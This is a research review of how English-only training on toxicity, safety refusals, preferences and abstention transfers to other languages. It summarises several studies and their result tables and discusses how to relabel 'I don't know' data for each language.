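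Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, found that English DPO reduced toxicity in other languages in all four models they trained, but it also had side effects. Llama 3.1 replied in the wrong language more often, and two Aya models became less fluent. In one example, Llama continued a German prompt with toxic German text before training and with non-toxic text in another language afterwards.

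The training method also matters. When Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned the models on acceptable English text, with no toxic examples to avoid, toxicity rose. This may explain a weaker result in *Breaking mBad!*, where Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and tested them in seven. They report poor transfer from English to Chinese and Hindi. Aya Expanse's average toxicity score was 23.1 before fine-tuning; English training raised it by 2.0 points, while Spanish training lowered it by 10.4.

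The table behind these figures has a column for Amharic, which the study didn't cover, and none for Chinese, so its headings have probably shifted by one column. If so, English training raised toxicity by 12.9 points in Chinese but lowered it by 3.3 in Hindi, which doesn't support the claim about Hindi. Either way, toxicity in English changed by less than two points, so there was hardly any improvement to transfer to other languages.

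One of Neplenbroek and colleagues' tests comes closer to abstention. It consists of multiple-choice questions in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish about people in a short text. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is "not enough information", but models often choose an answer that fits a stereotype. Fine-tuning on 95,000 English sentences written to counter bias lowered the bias score in most cases. However, the score also falls if a model still guesses but only half its guesses fit the stereotype. The training also sharply reduced the models' accuracy on general knowledge questions.

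### Safety refusals

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* directly compares English-only and multilingual training. The researchers started from 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama that other developers had altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. They used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals to harmful answers, then tested them on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The low-resource languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

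| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B, all languages | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English training removed most of the harmful answers in every language. The study still concludes that English training alone isn't enough, and the 70B results support this. After English training, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. But the twelve-language set is twelve times larger, so some of its advantage may come from more examples. The 8B model did slightly better with English alone.

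The researchers also trained the 8B model in one language at a time. Training in English worked best, leaving 2.5% of answers harmful on average, compared with 20.8% for Latvian. But after English training, the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language.

These results probably overstate how well abstention would transfer. The original Llama models had already learned to refuse harmful requests in several languages, and the alteration may have left much of that ability intact. If so, English training may have restored an old behaviour rather than taught a new one. The test also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of 0%.

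### Following instructions in Finnish

A model that learns to abstain in English might make the right decision about a Finnish question but reply in English. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (*Got Compute, but No Data*, 2025) found this kind of mismatch in Poro 34B, a model trained on English, Finnish and computer code. They fine-tuned it on 4,692 English conversations, with or without Finnish translations, and tested it on 510 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as including certain keywords. They then further trained the version fine-tuned on all the data, using English preference pairs, Finnish pairs or both.

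| Training data | Finnish instructions followed | Replies in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| English conversations only | 31.4% | 47.5% |
| English and 10% of the Finnish conversations | 32.7% | 90.0% |
| English and all the Finnish conversations | 34.5% | 95.7% |
| All conversations, then English preference pairs | 36.7% | 94.7% |
| All conversations, then Finnish preference pairs | 36.0% | 95.5% |
| All conversations, then both sets of pairs | 37.8% | 95.5% |

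After training only in English, the model followed Finnish instructions almost as well as the version trained on all the Finnish data, but less than half of its replies were in Finnish. Training on about 400 Finnish conversations raised that share to 90%. A few hundred examples might also be enough to teach a model to say "I don't know" in the user's language.

English preference pairs helped in Finnish at least as much as Finnish pairs did. But the model had trained on thousands of Finnish conversations before the preference stage, so the result shows only that this stage can be in English.

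### Preference training in one language or several

CROCO (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) is a method for training a model on preferences among its own replies. The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had the model write 64 replies to each prompt in each language. A second model, trained on English preferences, scored the replies. For each prompt, the preferred reply was the one with the highest score, and the rejected reply was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

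The next table shows EuroLLM-9B's results on language and knowledge tests. The last three columns give the change in score after training on pairs in English, in the language of the test, or in all seven languages.

| Test language | Original score | English pairs | Pairs in the test language | Pairs in all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| German | 47.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
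| Spanish | 51.8 | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| French | 52.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −0.7 | +3.6 | −1.3 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that translating the data helps. Pairs in the test language did beat English pairs in four of the six languages, but their higher average depends on Italian. In the other five languages, the average gain was 0.6 points with English pairs, 0.3 with pairs in the test language and 0.8 with pairs in all seven languages. For languages like these, English pairs seem to work about as well. Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on pairs in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. It improved in all four, but they didn't test whether English pairs would have done the same.

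Ordinary fine-tuning on translated examples was much worse. It lowered the Italian score by 7.6 points, compared with 4.7 for fine-tuning on the English originals. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that DPO only requires the preferred reply to be better than the rejected one, which can be true even if both contain translation errors, whereas fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the errors.

### Evening out what a model knows

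If a model could answer the same questions in every language, English labels for abstention would be correct in all of them. Two methods bring models closer to answering the same questions across languages, but neither trains them to abstain.

#### Training on translation

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, propose Fact-aware Multilingual Selective Synergy (FaMSS). Like the translation training that improved Xiao and colleagues' probes, it aims to bring a model's activations in different languages closer together. The method works as follows:

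1. Collect translations between English and eight other languages, including many factual passages from Wikipedia.
2. Run the same sentences through the model in all nine languages and measure the distance between the activations for each pair of languages. Use the layer where the languages are closest on average, such as layer 14 in Gemma-7B.
3. Group the languages that are close together in that layer.
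4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on translation into each language separately, and measure how far this moves all the languages towards English. Select the best language from each group.
5. Fine-tune the original model on translation from English into the selected languages, adding some ordinary English text so that it forgets less of what it knows.

In step 4, the score for a language ℓ is

contribution(ℓ) = Σₖ [*d*(English, *k*) − *d*ℓ(English, *k*)]

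where *d* is the distance to each language *k* before training on ℓ, and *d*ℓ is the distance afterwards. Selection matters because languages can interfere with one another. Training Gemma to translate into French, for example, moved Chinese further from English. Training on three selected languages (German, Chinese and Arabic) worked better than training on all of them.

Liu and colleagues tested the models in nine languages on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful replies by the share of informative ones, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score zero. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. The Gemma figure for English after training comes from the model's reported average over all nine languages.

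| Model | English | Average of the other eight languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36.6 → 44.9 | 30.9 → 36.5 | 5.7 → 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.0 → 39.6 | 27.6 → 29.9 | 8.4 → 9.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 25.7 → about 38 | 21.7 → 31.2 | 4.0 → about 7 |

The models became more truthful in most languages, including some that the training left out. In French, for example, Gemma's score rose from 17.7% to 22.2%. But the gap between English and the other languages widened in all three models.

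Consistency (how often a model gives the same answer in different languages) is more relevant to abstention labels. On a separate knowledge test, the consistency score rose from 28.6% to 40.8% for LLaMA-3 and from 45.1% to 46.3% for Mistral, but fell from 54.2% to 52.0% for Gemma.

#### Training on the majority answer

In *CALM*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) train a model directly to give consistent answers across languages. The model answers each multiple-choice question several times in each language, explaining its reasoning. The most common answer across all languages becomes the preferred one, whether or not it is right, and answers in English count no more than the others. The researchers pair a reply that gives the preferred answer with each reply that gives a different one, and translate the preferred reply into the other reply's language. They then train the model on these pairs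 with DPO. If the model recalls a fact in several languages, this training can correct its answer in another.

On common-sense questions in six languages, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.1% in English and from 55.9% to 60.4% on average in the other five. That narrowed the gap from 17.2 to 13.7 points. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose slightly more in English than in the other languages (8.0 points against 7.5), so the gap didn't narrow.

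The majority answer is often wrong. Wang and colleagues also trained models only on the pairs in which it was right, but this did not work significantly better. Training on wrong majority answers could harm a model that has to abstain. Disagreement between a model's answers is a useful sign that it doesn't know, and this method trains the model to remove that disagreement, which it could do by giving the same wrong answer in every language. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this makes wrong answers harder to detect.

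### Why abstention is different from toxicity

Toxic texts and harmful requests usually stay toxic or harmful in translation, though some insults work in only one culture. A developer can therefore translate them and keep their labels. A question labelled as unknown may need a different label after translation, because the label also depends on what the model can recall in each language.

Training can also reduce toxicity without teaching a model to distinguish between prompts. Turning down the 36 neurons in mGPT improves its toxicity score by making toxic text less likely after any prompt. English training on abstention could likewise just strengthen the general tendency to decline that Itai and colleagues found inside models. The toxicity and refusal results therefore make it plausible that English training would make a model abstain more often in Slovenian, but they don't show that it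 would abstain on the right questions.

To refuse only harmful requests, a model must distinguish them from harmless ones. A closer comparison with saying "I don't know" would therefore include harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, and count how many the model refuses in each language. Even then, the correct decision would be the same in every language.

### Translated labels and labels for each language

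Translating an English abstention dataset and keeping its labels produces two kinds of error. Questions that the model can answer only in English get the label "answer" in the other language, and questions it can answer only in the other language get the label "I don't know". Let *a* be the model's accuracy in English and *b* its accuracy in the other language. Then

share of wrong labels ≥ |*a* − *b*|

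The share equals this minimum if the model can answer in its stronger language every question that it can answer in its weaker one. Otherwise, it is higher. The table applies the formula to Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, before and after they trained it on majority answers.

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Minimum wrong labels before | Minimum wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
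| English | 73.1% | 74.1% | – | – |
| French | 60.8% | 65.0% | 12.3% | 9.1% |
| Italian | 59.8% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| German | 57.5% | 60.9% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| Chinese | 52.1% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 16.5% |
| Japanese | 49.2% | 53.6% | 23.9% | 20.5% |

The original Llama model answers 731 of 1,000 questions correctly in English but only 492 in Japanese. Labels translated from English would mark all 731 as questions to answer in Japanese, and at least 239 of those labels, about a third, would be wrong. Training on majority answers reduces this problem, but most of it remains. The gap between the two languages could be larger for obscure facts than for these common-sense questions, where a model can guess among the options.

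The effect of a wrong label depends on the training method. Fine-tuning trains the model to give a Japanese answer that it can't recall. The model may memorize that answer, but it may also learn to guess on similar questions. In preference training, the wrong label ranks the correct answer above "I don't know", which discourages the model from abstaining on a question it would get wrong.

Reinforcement learning on Japanese questions doesn't use stored labels, because each reward reflects what the model can currently answer in Japanese. For this to work, the scoring program must recognize Japanese answers and abstentions.

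#### Relabelling the data

To make labels for fine-tuning or preference training in Japanese, a developer would have to:

1. translate the questions and check the translations, so that a wrong answer doesn't just reflect a badly translated question;
2. collect reference answers in Japanese, including alternative spellings of names;
3. have the model answer each question several times in Japanese, without the option to abstain;
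4. mark the question as known or unknown according to how many of the answers are right;
5. write the training replies in Japanese, with an answer for known questions and a natural way of saying "I don't know" for the rest.

Grading the answers is harder than generating them. Ten answers to each of 20,000 questions make 200,000 per language, far fewer than the 1.28 million replies per language that Zhang and colleagues generated for CROCO. Datta and colleagues' simple check for the reference answer agreed with human judgement less often in other languages than in English. Each correct answer that the check misses makes a question the model can answer look like one it can't, so training teaches the model to decline it.

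Translated questions rarely cover facts that a model knows only in Japanese, so a dataset would also need some questions originally written in Japanese, to show the model when it should answer in Japanese but not in English. In a language the model knows poorly, the developer may have to balance known and unknown questions so that "I don't know" isn't the target answer for most of them.

Training on translation or on majority answers changes what the model can answer, which also makes existing labels out of date. The developer should therefore do this training before labelling the questions.

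When a model can answer a question in English but not in Japanese, the developer can train it to reply in Japanese with either "I don't know" or a translation of the English answer. "I don't know" is accurate for the current model, but it teaches the model to respond differently in the two languages. The translated answer might help the model recall the fact in Japanese, but it encourages the model to answer before it reliably can. Training on the translated answer is safer if the developer checks afterwards, on questions left out of the training, that the model's Japanese answers have improved.
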